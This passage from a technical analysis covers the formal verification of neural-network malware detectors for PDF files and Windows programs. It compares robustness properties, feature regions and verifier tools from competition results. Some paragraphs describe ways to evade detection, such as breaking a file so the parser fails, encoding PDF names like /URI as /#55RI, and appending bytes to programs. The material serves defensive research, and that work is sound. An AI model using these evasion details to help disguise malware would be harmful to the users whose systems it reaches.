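The object-graph detector has no certificate. Reverse mimicry dates from 2013 and was not designed for this detector, and an attacker who knew about the graph could choose where to attach the payload. The detector's 98% under the gradient attack is also hard to compare with the path network's 0%, because the attack on the graph changes edges between objects, while the attack on the path network flips path features.

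Proving anything about such a detector would be difficult with current tools. In the 2025 verification competition described by Kaulen and colleagues, the best tool solved 62.5% of the questions about two vision transformers, image classifiers with an architecture related to BERT's. The benchmark left out the easiest questions, but the networks had only about 70,000 parameters, far fewer than this BERT model.

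### Files that the parser cannot read

Liu and colleagues ran six common parsers on the two collections and counted the files on which each stopped early. The parser borb stopped early on 5,971 files, pdfrw on 4,640, Poppler on 632 and MuPDF on 238. Hidost uses Poppler, which stopped early on about 1% of the files if the test covered all 65,000 or so. That is close to the share of malicious test files that Chen and colleagues lost.

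If the parser fails, there is no vector to certify and the network never runs, so the result depends on a rule elsewhere in the system. If that rule lets unreadable files through, an attacker can evade the detector by damaging a file in a way that stops the parser but not Acrobat Reader. Properties A to E do not cover this attack. Blocking unreadable files would prevent it, but would also block harmless documents with similar damage. The counts don't separate malicious files from benign ones, so it is unclear how many harmless documents would be blocked.

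A parser can also repair the file. Liu and colleagues wrote one, called Poir, that closes unfinished strings, supplies an empty object when a referenced one is missing, and searches for objects directly when the cross-reference table is wrong. It had no failures in their test, but they designed it after studying malformed PDF malware. Poir could also finish parsing a file yet read it differently from Acrobat, in which case the certificate may apply to a vector that describes a different document from the one the victim opens.

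The PDF format lets a writer replace a letter in a name with its numerical code, so /URI can become /#55RI. Liu and colleagues note that this can prevent extraction of the correct path features. If the extractor does not decode the name, the old path disappears from the vector, as it would after a deletion, but the file still works. A proof of property A would cover such renaming within one subtree, provided the new spelling is not also on the feature list. Some vectors in the deletion boxes that appear to describe broken files may therefore belong to working malware. This follows from the definition of the boxes, but neither paper reports testing it.

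### What a small change means in a program

Structural path features all have the same meaning, since a path either exists or does not. Features of Windows programs are much more varied. Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study*, verified detectors trained on BODMAS, a dataset of 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign programs collected in 2019 and 2020. Each program has 2,381 features, of the following types:

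| Feature type | Number | Approximate range | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashed categories, whole numbers | 1,531 | −8 million to 1.6 billion | Hash of the target system type |
| Other hashed categories | 560 | −650 to 15 | Hash of the original file |
| Whole numbers with a large range | 34 | 0 to 4.3 billion | Count of a given byte value |
| Memory-related | 16 | 0 to 4 billion | File size |
| Categories | 8 | 0 to 65,000 | Machine type |
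| Continuous | 5 | 5 to 200,000 | Entropy of the file |
| Binary | 5 | 0 to 1 | Presence of a debug section |
| No type given | 222 | −31 to 60 | None given |

A standard robustness test lets every feature vary by the same small amount. Robinette and colleagues object that such a change must mean something for the feature in question. A program cannot have a tenth of a debug section, and adding 1% to the code for a machine type does not produce a slightly different machine. They therefore scale each change to the feature's range and, in some tests, let only suitable features vary:

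|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε(maxᵢ − minᵢ) if feature i may vary, and x′ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise.

The networks are tiny, with either no hidden layer or one hidden layer of 4 or 16 units. The table gives the percentage of 100 programs for which the verifier nnenum proved that the label stays correct. Only 43% of the programs are malicious, so these figures are not directly comparable with VRA, which counts only malware.

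| Features that may vary | ε | No hidden layer | 4 units | 16 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,381 | 0.01% | 94 | 99 | 100 |
| All 2,381 | 0.1% | 19 | 31 | 34 |
| 39 continuous and whole-number | 0.1% | 96 | 99 | 100 |
| 34 whole-number | 1% | 68 | 90 | 92 |
| 5 continuous | 10% | 56 | 81 | 82 |

A proof took about half a second on average with nnenum and at most about one second with NNV, a tool from the researchers' university.

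At ε = 0.1%, certified accuracy for the simplest network rises from 19% to 96% when only 39 features may vary. Robinette and colleagues take this as evidence that the choice of meaningful features matters. It does matter, but the comparison also changes the number of features that vary. For a network without a hidden layer, the worst score in favour of the correct label is exactly

s(x) − ε Σ |wᵢ|(maxᵢ − minᵢ),

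where the sum runs over the features that may vary. Removing 2,342 terms from the sum can only raise this score, whatever the features mean.

These regions also aren't derived from any particular edit to a program. Appending bytes changes a program's size, entropy and byte counts together. The paper's table lists file size as a memory-related feature, so the tests with 39 features hold it fixed. The region in those tests would then exclude any program even one byte longer than the original.

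NNV's *Malware Detection*, a tutorial based on this study, lists file size among the features that vary but fixes hash values, on the grounds that an attacker cannot change a file's SHA-256 hash without changing the entire program. Changing one byte is enough to change the hash. Since any edit produces a new hash that the attacker cannot easily choose, a region meant to cover real edits should let such a feature vary widely.

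*NNV3* (2026) describes a malware benchmark motivated by specific edits, such as appending benign bytes or modifying non-code sections. A certificate for these edits would have to include every feature they affect, much as Chen and colleagues derived their boxes from changes to subtrees.

### Current tools on malware networks

Robinette and colleagues also verified networks that identify a program's malware family from a picture. Each byte becomes a grey pixel, the software shrinks the picture to 64 by 64 pixels, and the network chooses one of 25 families. The region lets every pixel vary by up to three of the 255 grey levels. On the largest network, nnenum certified 64% of 125 pictures at that limit, averaging 43 seconds each, while NNV certified 67%, averaging 710 seconds. This region has little to do with evasion, because shifting every byte slightly would ruin the program, and the proof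 only concerns which malware family the network chooses.

The verification competition has a benchmark called Malbeware that appears to use the same networks. Kaulen and colleagues list it as malware classification, with about 4,000 inputs and between 102,000 and 1.5 million parameters, but do not describe the property being verified. These sizes fit, since a network that connects 4,096 pixels directly to 25 families has 4,096 × 25 + 25 = 102,425 parameters, and one with 16 filters of three by three pixels would have about 1.5 million. If the networks are the same, the property is probably that small changes to the pixels do not change the predicted family.

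| Tool, 2025 | Proofs | Counterexamples | Share of 150 questions solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 131 | 19 | 100% |
| NeuralSAT | 127 | 19 | 97.3% |
| PyRAT | 121 | 18 | 92.7% |
| nnenum | 125 | 12 | 91.3% |
| CORA | 88 | 9 | 64.7% |
| NNV | 49 | 4 | 35.3% |

α,β-CROWN, which builds on Beta-CROWN, took about 6.2 seconds on some of these questions, including about 6 seconds to start up. In the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues, it took roughly 0.3 seconds for some Malbeware proofs and a second for some counterexamples. It won the competition again, ahead of Vibecheck and PyRAT.

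The choice of tool matters, since NNV solved only a third of the questions that α,β-CROWN solved. The tools also differ in reliability. Another 2025 benchmark, SoundnessBench, has 50 questions with hidden counterexamples, so any reported proof must be wrong. NeuralSAT reported 12 proofs and CORA reported 18. α,β-CROWN found all 50 counterexamples, though its own team had submitted the benchmark. Kaulen and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to output checkable proofs, which would make such errors much easier to catch.

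In 2025, the organisers found that rounding could make the same counterexample violate a property on one machine but not on another. Under the 2026 rules, they therefore test every counterexample with fixed software versions and no longer accept one whose input lies slightly outside the stated region. A malware detector could have the same problem if it runs on different hardware from the verifier. A sensible precaution would be to prove that the malicious score exceeds the benign score by more than any plausible rounding error.

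### Byte pairs as features

A 2026 benchmark, *A Malware Detection Model as a Benchmark for Neural Network Verification*, is closer to the PDF problem because its features are also binary. Its detector records which pairs of adjacent bytes occur anywhere in a Windows program, keeping 1,000 of the 65,536 (256²) possible pairs. The detector has one hidden layer, apparently with 512 units, which would give it about 514,000 parameters. The benchmark's data files list about 77,000 programs.

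Insertion would be a natural property to verify here. Windows usually ignores extra bytes at the end of a program, so an attacker can add byte pairs there without changing the code. Writing two chosen pairs next to each other creates a third where they meet, but the detector's list includes few of the possible pairs, so the attacker can usually find filler that adds no other listed pairs. Most corners of an insertion box would therefore correspond to working programs, unlike in the PDF boxes, and a counterexample with only zeros and ones would be close to a usable attack.

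A guarantee against all such additions would have the same drawback as property E. A large program contains many different byte pairs, including most of those in a small one. If a detector had to flag a small malicious program with any pairs added, it would probably also have to flag many large harmless programs.

### Could current tools check the PDF network?

The PDF network's size should not be an obstacle. It has about 744,000 parameters and 3,514 inputs, which is within the range of the Malbeware networks, and its boxes fit the competition's standard format. But none of the 25 benchmarks scored in 2025 included a PDF detector, so the competition provides only indirect evidence.

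Running time looks manageable for Robust A+B, the network with the best balance of proofs and false alarms. At 0.3 seconds per box, all 143,472 boxes for property B would take about 12 hours. Starting with the 278 files that have no proof yet would make more sense, and they have at most 11,676 boxes in total. Even at 144 seconds per box, the longest average time limit that the competition's rules would allow for 150 questions, those boxes would take less than three weeks on one machine.

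The tools are less certain to reach an answer, because insertion boxes are much wider than the regions in most pixel benchmarks. α,β-CROWN would probably prove many more boxes for Robust A+B, because verified training has already made that network's bounds fairly tight. The network retrained on edited files is harder to verify, and large boxes such as the one for /Root/Pages could still time out.

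Fractional counterexamples, in which some inputs are not exactly 0 or 1, would be another complication. Existing tools can exclude them with a method from SAT ReLU, a 2025 benchmark. The method adds a second output to the network that is positive whenever an input is fractional, and a counterexample counts only if that output is not positive. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 of the benchmark's questions, but none had more than 100 inputs. The method needs two extra hidden units per input, so the /Root/Pages box alone could require 2,390 more units in a network that now has 400.
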